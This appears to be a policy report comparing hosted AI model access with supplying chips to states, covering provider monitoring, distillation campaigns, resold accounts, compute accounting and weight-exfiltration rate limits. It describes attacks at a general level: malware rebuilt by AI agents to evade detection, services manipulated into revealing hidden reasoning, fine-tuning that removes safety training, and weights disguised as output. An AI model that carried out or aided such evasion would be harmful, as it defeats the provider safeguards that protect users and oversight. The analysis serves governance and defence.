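# Giving states access to hosted AI models or to the computing hardware itself

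## What does a state receive under each arrangement?

A state that does not build advanced AI itself can get it from abroad in two broad ways. A foreign company can run a finished AI model and let the state's ministries, firms and researchers use it over a network. Alternatively, the state can rent or buy AI chips and decide what runs on them. Companies and aid donors already offer both. The choice matters for international security because a country that supplies AI may want the recipient to use it without training dangerous systems of its own.

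Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 people, while the recommended number is four. In January the Associated Press, in *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026), reported that the country would try out AI tools in more than 50 clinics, with money from the Gates Foundation and the American developer OpenAI. A month later Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with the Rwandan government. Government developers get Claude and the programming tool Claude Code, plus training and credits to spend on the company's models. Anthropic also agrees to support the Ministry of Health's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality. Rwanda receives accounts and help with using them, while the models stay on machines that Anthropic or its partners run.

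The ministry could have asked for computing hardware instead. In March 2026 the University of Cape Town announced a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) on which African researchers are to develop, train and test AI systems locally (*UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). It is part of a £58 million programme that the British and Canadian governments fund jointly. A cluster like that would give a health ministry more freedom but also much more work, because it comes without a model and staff would have to choose one, install it and keep it running. Both options also depend on infrastructure that clinics may lack. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, identifies unreliable electricity and internet connections as obstacles. Clinics lose access to a remote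 model when their connection fails, and a power cut shuts down a local cluster.

### Models, chips and cloud services

These models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, for example on medical notes in Kinyarwanda, and usually takes far less computing than the original training. Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, when a nurse asks a question, the chips combine it with the weights to produce an answer.

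A single training run takes far more computing than a single inference. But inference accounts for most AI computing overall because so many people use the finished models, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. At large scale, both need the same sort of data centre and chips.

An application programming interface, or API, lets one piece of software send requests to another. In the clinic, an app on a tablet would send the nurse's note through the API to the provider's servers. The reply would come back as text, and the model's weights would always stay on the servers.

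*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary for rented computing. It divides cloud services by how much the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run "arbitrary software" on them, including its own operating system. Under platform as a service, the customer installs its own applications with tools that the provider supports, but does not control the operating system or the storage. Under software as a service, the customer uses the provider's application through a browser or a program interface and can change a few settings at most. The definitions predate today's language models, but a hosted model fits the description of software as a service quite well, and a ministry that builds and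 hosts its own triage app with the provider's tools is using platform as a service. The words "arbitrary software" matter to a supplier worried about training, because an IaaS customer can start a training program as freely as it can start a chatbot.

### Five arrangements, from an account to a machine room

The lightest arrangement is the public API, where the state's users share servers with everyone else's. Most states already have this access. In January 2025, OpenAI's list of excluded countries contained seven UN members and parts of Ukraine, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). An agreement between governments therefore usually adds to this access, for example with free credits, staff training or some assurance that the service will continue, rather than creating it.

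A managed endpoint is a model service that the provider reserves for one customer and still operates itself. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes dedicated from shared hosting, and notes that the hosting organisation carries the infrastructure and its costs in both cases. The customer can often choose the country where the servers are located, which may be the deciding factor for a health ministry. Under Article 50 of *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy*, an organisation must store personal data inside Rwanda unless it holds a certificate that allows storage elsewhere. Transfers abroad must meet separate conditions, and under Article 49 public bodies acting in their official functions cannot rely on several of the usual grounds. The national cyber security authority grants the authorisation, according to allAfrica's *Why 2026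 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors*. Using a server in Virginia rather than Kigali therefore raises a legal question if the nurse's note names a patient.

When a country has no suitable data centre, the provider can run its model on hardware installed there. Cassava Technologies, an African technology group, does something close to this. It sells AI services through APIs from a facility in South Africa and plans to expand to Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco, according to its *Cassava scales African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. The arrangement is harder for a leading developer, because placing its most valuable weights on machines in another state's territory exposes them to theft, so some designs would seal the weights inside the hardware.

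Cassava's South African facility also rents out bare GPUs. Customers who rent cloud chips supply their own model. In September 2026 Vodafone Egypt and Cassava began to offer GPUs by subscription to Egyptian government bodies and businesses, with the data staying in Egypt, iAfrica reported in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*. Such a customer can train a model or download an open-weight one, whose weights anyone may copy, but it cannot install a closed model such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4, because the developers do not give out the weights.

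In the last arrangement, the recipient has chips on its own premises, like the Cape Town cluster. Institutions with fairly modest resources can do this. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes experiments in which AI-based public services ran on premises within small computing and financial budgets. Larger models need more hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a big open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even when compressed.

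The table shows who usually holds what. Logs record what users asked, how much computing they used and what the model answered. Encryption keys are secret numbers that unlock scrambled data, so someone who has the disk but not the key can't read it. The power switch is the practical ability to stop the service.

| Arrangement | Weights | Chips | Logs | Encryption keys | Power switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
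| Public API | Provider | Provider or its cloud partner | Provider; the user can keep copies of its own requests | Provider | Provider |
| Managed endpoint | Provider | Provider or its cloud partner | Provider, within limits that the contract sets | Provider; sometimes the recipient, for its stored data | Provider |
| Provider-run model on hardware inside the country | Provider, on machines in the recipient's territory | Provider, a local partner or the recipient | Provider, usually stored in the country | Provider for the weights; the recipient may hold those for its data | Provider for the model; recipient state for the building and its electricity |
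| Rented cloud chips | Recipient | Cloud provider | Recipient for requests and answers; cloud provider for usage and billing | Recipient can hold those for its stored data | Cloud provider |
| Chips on the recipient's premises | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |

Contracts can change some of these entries, especially those about encryption keys. A key also protects less than it may seem to, because chips ordinarily have to decrypt data before computing with it, which puts the readable data within easy reach of whoever controls the machine. The row for rented chips includes usage records because Mell and Grance treat metering of storage, processing and bandwidth as a defining feature of the cloud. How much a provider can infer from those records is a separate question from whether it can read a hosted model's conversations.

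The provider holds the weights when it runs the model inside the country, and the state holds them when it rents chips, even though the chips may stand in the same building in both cases. Location doesn't determine control in other arrangements either. Mell and Grance allow for a "private cloud" that a third party owns and operates on the customer's premises. iAfrica describes the Egyptian facility's sovereignty as "jurisdictional rather than structural" because the data stay under Egyptian law, while the chips come from Nvidia and the operator has its headquarters in Britain. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough autonomy over data, computing, the adaptation of models and safety controls. On that definition, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and a state can have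 a good deal of it over its data but very little over its chips.

States with the same type of arrangement may still have different permissions. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into the part of the model on offer (its outputs, code or weights), the permission attached to that part (to sample answers, inspect, fine-tune or modify), and the group that receives it. For example, two ministries could have managed endpoints from the same company, but one may be allowed to fine-tune the model while the other may only ask it questions. The provider can widen or narrow these permissions later, but not for a model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can retract the copies.

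### What suppliers share, and why

Policy researchers call many of these deals benefit sharing, which Dennis and colleagues define as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, they distinguish three things that a country or company could share. Development resources are the computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods that go into AI. Access to systems means access to applications, APIs, and open models. Financial proceeds are a portion of the industry's profits or of the tax on them.

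Under this scheme, a public API, a managed endpoint and a provider-run model inside the country all count as access, whereas rented or purchased chips count as development resources. The two categories overlap. Dennis and colleagues place open-weight models under access, but a state with some chips can train such a model further. Their overview diagram also lists computing power under both headings, presumably because a model needs hardware to run on. They add that a development resource may be of little use by itself, as when a country has plenty of chips but few engineers.

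The report also finds three motives behind the calls for sharing, including inclusive growth and technological self-determination. Advocates of inclusive growth want AI to raise incomes and improve services such as health and education in poorer countries, where the benefits might otherwise arrive late. Advocates of self-determination want those countries to be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own values and interests, without undue outside control. They fear that most states will depend on foreign AI systems and have no influence over how those systems develop.

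Geopolitical motives for sharing AI are found mainly in the states that lead in it. Such a state may share to win partners and markets, or to spread defensive tools that protect everyone, such as those against cyberattacks. It may also make access conditional on safety rules, as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s tied help with civilian nuclear technology to limits on weapons. It may also hope to make a race less intense, since a country that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to rush into risky development. Dennis and colleagues are cautious about this last hope. In some models of competition, sharing technology can make a race worse, because a state that has nearly caught up may decide to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out.

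Clare, Manning and Dennis match the motives to the options in the summary of the same name. Sharing resources serves self-determination best but raises the most concern about the spread of dangerous technology. Sharing access looks more feasible, though it needs safeguards against misuse. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility, but it may do little for a country that wants to take part in developing AI.

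### Why the difference matters for nonproliferation

Dennis and colleagues consider computing power an attractive gift partly because it is flexible, since the recipient can use it to train new models, fine-tune existing ones or run applications. That flexibility is a problem for a supplier that wants to prevent dangerous training. Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a typical bomb, but a chip used to answer clinic questions during the day can be used for training at night with different software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore ranks computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material or even DNA synthesis machines.

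The danger of giving a state hardware depends on how much it receives. Eight H100s can run a large open-weight model, but large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips, which Sastry and colleagues describe as conspicuous because of the space and electricity they need. A ministry with one rack of hardware could fine-tune a model but could not train one to rival the leading models. Larger clusters are more worrying, as are small ones that a state might combine.

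A supplier might try to limit a state to running models by delivering chips designed for inference. Some manufacturers, including Groq and Amazon, already make chips especially suited to inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that buyers could probably use some of these for training without much effort. A credible inference-only chip would have to be deliberately bad at training, and the same paper estimates that this is one to four years away. Inspections could instead restrict how chips are used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement under which inspectors would check that declared chips carry out permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and no large-scale training.

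A state with API access receives only the model's outputs, so it has no weights to alter and no spare computing to redirect. It could still collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, but it would need chips from somewhere else. Companies may restrict their APIs to prevent such imitation, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that the restrictions can also block uses of great social value. A ban on training covers only part of what a supplier might fear, because a model that is good enough at dangerous research is a hazard in the wrong hands even if nobody retrains it.

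### What each side wants

Supplier states want influence and customers as well as safety, and the commercial motive can be strong, as it was in Egypt. Before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September 2026, the Chinese company Huawei had bid to build a data centre there, and the US government responded by promoting a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to AFP's *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026). A supplier in that position has to weigh the risk that its chips will be used to train a dangerous model against the risk that a competitor will supply the chips instead. The companies want to be paid, to keep their model weights secret and to avoid blame for misuse. To avoid that blame, they want some view of what customers do.

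Recipients want services that work for their own people. About 75 percent of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, and Audace Niyonkuru, head of the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that clinical tools that don't support the language would be a serious barrier to care. In its account of the Anthropic deal, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation refers to strong country ownership and AI grounded in local priorities. The United Nations Development Programme goes further in *Africa's AI Moment*, arguing that Africa cannot have an AI future without its own AI infrastructure, meaning GPUs, data centres, sovereign clouds and power.

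They also want the service to last, and the American restrictions of June 2026 gave them more reason to worry that it might not. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) urges dependent states to seek standing assurances of access from the supplier's government and to rehearse switching to open-weight models at home. It notes that the United States takes a similar approach in a directive from the same month, which tells American national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Egypt hedges by dealing with Cassava, Nvidia, Huawei and others at once.

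The aims of recipients and suppliers conflict most directly over training. Dennis and colleagues warn that an agreement could undermine the recipient's ability to build technology independently if it forbids the recipient to develop competing models or ties it to one company's cloud. But a supplier whose main aim is nonproliferation enters the agreement in order to place some restriction on what the recipient may train.

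## What can a provider see and stop when it serves the model?

When the Rwandan health ministry's triage app sends a nurse's note to a hosted model, the provider can record or refuse the request at several points before an answer comes back. These powers are a supplier's main reason to prefer hosting a model over handing over chips. They also let a foreign company read what the ministry asks.

### From the clinic to the model and back

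The request arrives with an API key, a secret string that identifies the ministry's account. The provider rejects requests from accounts that it has closed or never approved. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's cloud, and more briefly Amazon's, as of May 2026. All four companies tie each request to an authenticated account, and Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. Because the key identifies the ministry rather than the nurse, requests from anyone who steals it would also appear to come from the ministry.

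The provider then compares the request with the account's rate limit, which caps how much a customer can send in a minute. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's published limits ran from 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens in the highest. The provider can slow a whole country's use or let it grow by changing these limits.

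Next, the provider sends the request to a data centre and logs the region. As the model works, the provider counts the tokens the model reads and writes, including those in its reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. The provider can also search that reasoning for signs of misuse. Ansari warns against relying too heavily on the written reasoning, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

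Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, can screen both the nurse's note and the model's reply. Anthropic screens on its own servers, Amazon sells a filter that the customer configures, Google lets customers set thresholds for several kinds of harm, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's software has to call. A customer can skip a check that its own software has to call, so a supplier worried about misuse would want the provider to run the checks itself.

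A provider may keep records of requests to its models for months. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days, with a separate 60-day scheme for certain advanced models. These logs let the provider compare requests over time and across accounts, which can reveal kinds of misuse that are invisible in a single request. If the provider finds something wrong, it can slow, suspend or close the account. It can also retire the model or replace it with a safer version for every user at once. By contrast, Solaiman and colleagues point out that a model running on machines the provider doesn't control is hard or impossible to monitor.

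### Which controls hold against a state?

Ansari sorts these measures and others into a list of twenty. Six monitor what a service is doing, seven verify that the monitoring results are true, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the twenty are rated "deployable", meaning that they rest on technology at least one major provider already uses commercially. These include account identification, token counts, output filters, rate limits and suspension. A deployable measure may still be weak against a determined opponent. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed exactly on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

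Three of the five measures that aren't ready would give outsiders proof of what happened. For example, secure hardware could certify which model handled a request, but no provider in the survey offered this through its model API. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer work for small models but are far too slow for the largest ones. So the provider can see a great deal, while the ministry or an international inspector mostly has to trust the provider about which model ran and what the logs contain.

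Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty measures adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. If the state instead runs the model on its own infrastructure, Ansari rates none adequate and seventeen plainly inadequate, because nearly all the measures depend on the operator's cooperation. These ratings are the clearest available comparison of the two arrangements in this report, because a state with hosted access is a user, while one with its own chips and weights is an operator.

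Only three of the twenty measures hold against a state. This count gives every measure equal weight, although suspending an account matters more to nonproliferation than logging citations. One of the three is the cryptographic signing of a model's calls to other software, which proves that a call is genuine but would do little to stop a ministry from misusing an answer.

### Does the dangerous capability stay with the provider?

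A state can use a hosted model's dangerous capabilities without obtaining its weights, which weakens the usual argument that hosting keeps those capabilities with the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with apparent links to Russian state espionage that used Claude to build and run hacking tools. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority. Anthropic could shut the activity down, which would have been impossible with a downloaded model, but the group had already stolen the data. Anthropic can also report only the operations it caught.

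Distillation goes further, because the recipient ends up with a model of its own. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report named seven laboratories and gave much larger numbers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
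|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

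The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection, and the two totals cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure growth.

Rate limits on individual accounts did little to prevent this. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged less than one exchange a minute, while Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute. The provider therefore has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are connected. Anthropic did this by comparing network addresses, payment methods, timing and other request data, and traced some accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released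 the model it was training.

OpenAI has described a similar problem. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, or about four each. The company then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. The operators were after the model's hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they manipulated the service into revealing this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. The company has since closed one such route. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that it still had to bring partner-hosted copies of its models up to the same level of protection. This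 matters to states because a managed endpoint may well run on a partner's cloud.

It seems very likely that copying took place on a large scale, though all the accusers have interests at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic favours tighter controls on chip exports to China. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. But three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic and OpenAI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six Chinese companies and describe distillation as the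 core of their development strategy.

How much capability the copies acquired is harder to determine. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, though the company can't quantify them precisely. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects. If that is right, blocking dangerous questions isn't enough, because the distilled model acquires general reasoning ability without the original's safeguards.

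There is some evidence that hosting can protect a model when the provider is strict. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to models it considered less well guarded. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public. But the protection is uneven, and the American agencies believe Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

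Distillation also requires chips to train the copy, so the risk is higher if a state with hosted access also has some hardware and an open-weight model to start from. A supplier that gives a ministry a generous API account and, under a separate programme, a rack of GPUs has provided both the access and the hardware needed for distillation, even if each looks harmless alone.

### Resold accounts and altered models

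People outside the government might also gain access to a government account. Chinese users buy access to American models through resellers, known as transfer stations, that disguise where requests come from. According to Lawfare, the customers include professors, students and software developers as well as AI companies. Agents for the resellers recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

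A ministry with free credits would be an attractive source for such a business. An official could sell the spare allowance, or a thief could steal the key. Anthropic describes one case in which criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a company. The provider would see traffic from a trusted customer's account and might hesitate to cut off a health service. Separate keys for each clinic or app, each with its own limit, would make a leak smaller and easier to find. They would also give the provider a more detailed view of the government's work.

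The ministry may want to fine-tune the hosted model too. Some providers sell this as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and runs a private version. Qi and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, found that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training. A customer could do this deliberately, and the altered model would answer requests that the original refuses.

Fine-tuning can remove a refusal that the model learned in training, but it doesn't affect safeguards outside the weights, such as a separate classifier, an account limit or the provider's power to suspend the service. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against a moderately capable person who alters the model, but deliberately does not count such outside controls, so the rating is probably too low for a fine-tuning service that the provider runs itself. The provider of such a service can also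 test the altered model before putting it into use. If the recipient downloads the model instead, they control the weights and everything around them, and can switch off every safeguard.

### What an output limit can and cannot protect

The model's weights could also be stolen. An ordinary user can't get them by asking, but an intruder or a dishonest employee with access to the provider's servers might try to send them out disguised as the model's normal answers. If the servers have no other way to send data out, a cap on output limits how fast the weights can leave.

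At 4 megabytes a second, copying out one terabyte (1,000,000 megabytes) takes 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. At 40 kilobytes a second, it takes about 290 days, well beyond the six months that a 2025 US rule used as its test for weight extraction. A terabyte is a realistic size for a large model. Solaiman and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes in its original form, and DeepSeek v3 about 1.3 terabytes. A thief could shorten the time by compressing the weights. The compressed Llama model is 405 gigabytes, which would take about 117 days to copy at the slower speed.

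A limit of 40 kilobytes a second may suit a small research group, but a country needs more. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes of text. Rwanda has roughly 14 million people and one health worker for every 1,000 of them, or about 14,000 health workers. If each received one answer every ten minutes, the service would send out about 70 kilobytes a second, and teachers, tax officials and software developers would add to that. At 4 megabytes a second, the service could give every resident about eight answers a day. That doesn't seem excessive for a country, but at the same rate a thief could copy out a terabyte of model weights in three days.

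The provider could cap each server's output instead of the country's total. This works if the intruder controls only one server. But a hundred servers capped at 40 kilobytes a second can together send 4 megabytes a second, and an intruder who controlled them all could take a different slice of the weights from each. An allowance large enough for a whole country therefore needs other defences too, such as isolating servers from each other and looking for output that doesn't resemble language. This matters more when the servers are in the recipient's territory, where the state has physical access to them.

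Output limits offer much less protection against distillation because the answers are so small. Anthropic's February report described about 16 million exchanges. At 3 kilobytes each, that many answers would total about 48 gigabytes and pass through the 40-kilobyte-per-second limit in two weeks. Answers that include long reasoning or computer code could be ten times as large, but would still get through in about five months.

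Volume does not distinguish a distiller from a busy health service either. If 14,000 health workers each asked 20 questions a day, they would produce 16 million exchanges in about two months. Anthropic lists very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and subjects that are especially useful for training a model as signs of distillation. A triage app shows the first two, since it sends the same instructions with every note. The provider should usually be able to rule out distillation from the subject matter, but only if it, or at least its software, reads the notes.

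The American agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. A wrongly suspected ministry might then receive slightly worse medical advice without knowing it, which could harm patients. An agreement between governments could rule this out by requiring the provider to refuse suspicious requests openly and tell the ministry why.

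### Who else can read the ministry's questions?

This monitoring can expose a recipient government's sensitive information to the provider. A ministry's questions can reveal an outbreak before the government announces it, or a weakness in a public computer system. Removing patients' names protects the patients, but the questions still show what the government is worried about. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and notes that the law on it is much less developed than the technology.

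Anthropic's September report incidentally shows how much a provider can see. Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency and exposed live passwords to a government database. A third was building a police system for a Chinese city. None of them had chosen to send anything to an American company, but Anthropic could read their requests, draw conclusions about who had sent them and describe them publicly. The customers also couldn't tell which model was answering, because they had no tools to verify it.

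Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities where it considers this appropriate, so a government can obtain information without compelling disclosure, though it may also have the legal power to do so. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control in response to valid legal process, even if the data are stored abroad. Other supplier states have their own powers, so a recipient worried about American demands would gain little by moving to a Chinese provider unless it objected less to Chinese access.

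A ministry can seek a contract under which the provider doesn't store its requests or the model's answers. OpenAI offers approved customers a version of its service with zero data retention, and another that leaves customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. This helps protect the ministry because courts and thieves can't obtain records that don't exist. But the provider still has to process each request in readable form, and it keeps billing records that show when and how heavily the ministry used the service. The ministry also can't check that the provider deleted its data, and the provider's government might later order it to start recording.

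Zero retention also makes it harder for the supplier to detect misuse. A classifier can still check each request as it passes, but detecting slow distillation requires comparing requests over days or weeks. A supplier might accept deletion for an ordinary model and refuse it for one with dangerous abilities. It could also compromise by deleting the text quickly and keeping counts and patterns for a long time. That would probably catch a sudden surge in use, but might miss someone who distilled the model slowly through traffic that looked like a clinic's.

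The other common reply is to keep the data in the country. Google lets customers choose regions and, for many models, hold their own encryption keys. In May 2026, Anthropic's direct service offered only US or worldwide processing, though narrower regions were available through cloud partners. Local storage helps with a law such as Rwanda's and puts the data within reach of local courts and regulators. But the location a provider reports is usually where its service admitted and routed the request, which doesn't prove where the chips were. Local storage also doesn't change the provider's nationality, so an American company that runs an endpoint in Kigali and can read its logs from home may still have to produce them for an American court. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips work on them, could reduce this exposure, but none of the four providers offered it through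 their model APIs when Ansari surveyed them.

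## What can a provider see and stop when it supplies the chips?

The Rwandan ministry could avoid much of this exposure by renting chips and running an open-weight model on them. The nurses' notes would still sit on a cloud company's machines, but the company would not generate the answers and would not normally read the notes. This privacy also limits what the supplier can see, because a company that rents out chips knows mainly who is paying and how much hardware they use, not which model they run or what people ask it.

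### The four roles of a cloud company

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. They describe four roles for these companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They wrote mainly about American regulation, but a company could take on the same roles when it rents chips to a foreign government.

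The provider secures the building, the network and the hardware, while the customer secures its own software, passwords and data. Heim and colleagues expect these protections to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers who work for a state. If a ministry fine-tunes a capable model on rented chips, another state may therefore be able to steal it.

Record-keeping needs the least change, because companies already record who rented which machines, and for how long, for billing. After an incident, investigators could use those records to trace a dangerous model back to the customer who trained it, although customers can give false names or hide their location. For large rentals, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's real owners. Even when the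 customer is easy to identify, such as a health ministry, it is harder to find out who else uses its allocation. Other users might include universities, private firms or a military laboratory.

To verify how customers use its chips, the provider would ask them to declare their work and compare the declarations with measurements. It would first list the few types of cluster it offers that could train a leading model, so it would never need to check most customers. It would then record what training and inference look like on those clusters, automatically compare new work with the recordings, and ask the customer to explain any unclear result.

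The company enforces its rules through its control of the customer's account. It can reduce the number of chips, stop a suspicious job, close the account, or hold back a large cluster until the customer proves that it has permission to train. But it can't block one particular model, because it would have to read the customer's code or data to know which model was running. The provider of a hosted model can refuse a question about making a pathogen and still answer nurses' questions, while a cloud company with the same worry may have to shut down machines that clinics depend on. Closing the account also achieves little once the customer has copied a finished model's weights to another computer.

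### What the company can see from outside

The table follows Heim and colleagues, who drew on companies' privacy policies and on six interviews with cloud providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Information | Does the cloud company normally have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and network addresses | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
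| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some companies collect it | Yes, but probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and model | No | Not collected |

Traffic records can reveal a lot about how a customer is using the chips, even if the customer encrypts the contents. A clinic service exchanges short messages with the outside world all day and few at night. In a large training run, the machines exchange a great deal of data with each other for weeks and very little with anyone else. The company can measure both patterns because it carries the traffic.

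None of these records shows what the work is for. A customer could run the same training program on the same cluster, at the same speed, to make a model that reads X-rays or one that designs toxins.

Cloud companies' policy is to stay out of customers' code and data, and their terms usually allow access only for maintenance or when the law compels it. Customers could instead volunteer proof of what they ran, because chips such as Nvidia's H100 support confidential computing, which can certify the computation without exposing the data. Nobody had fully validated this technique in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote, but they hope customers will eventually use it to prove, for example, that they did not train on a certain dataset.

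### Counting the computation

The company can estimate how much computing a customer did from records that it already keeps. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and in its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

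A licensing threshold in the US export rule summarised in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) corresponds to a cluster of 758 H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, it takes about 39 days to reach 10^24 operations (FLOP), which is in the range where proposed treaties would restrict training.

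The result depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. At 34% utilisation, the same run takes 45 days. If the customer uses 8-bit numbers, many chips can do twice as many operations in the same time, so a provider that assumes 16-bit work would count only half the operations. The provider can improve the estimate by reading the counters inside the chips or measuring how much data moves through their memory. But its billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, already give the right order of magnitude.

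Compute accounting is most useful for ruling out large training runs by small customers. A ministry with eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a provider can rule out a run of that size without inspecting the ministry's work. The 758-chip cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for reporting training runs under a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. With their utilisation of 34% and the peak speed used here, the formula gives about 38,000, so their estimate may be somewhat high, but few customers rent even the smaller number.

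For larger customers, the total puts an upper limit on what they could have trained but doesn't show whether they trained anything. In a year, the 758 chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The ministry's bill would look the same whether it used all of that to answer nurses' questions or used about a tenth for one training run of 10^24 FLOP and the rest for the nurses.

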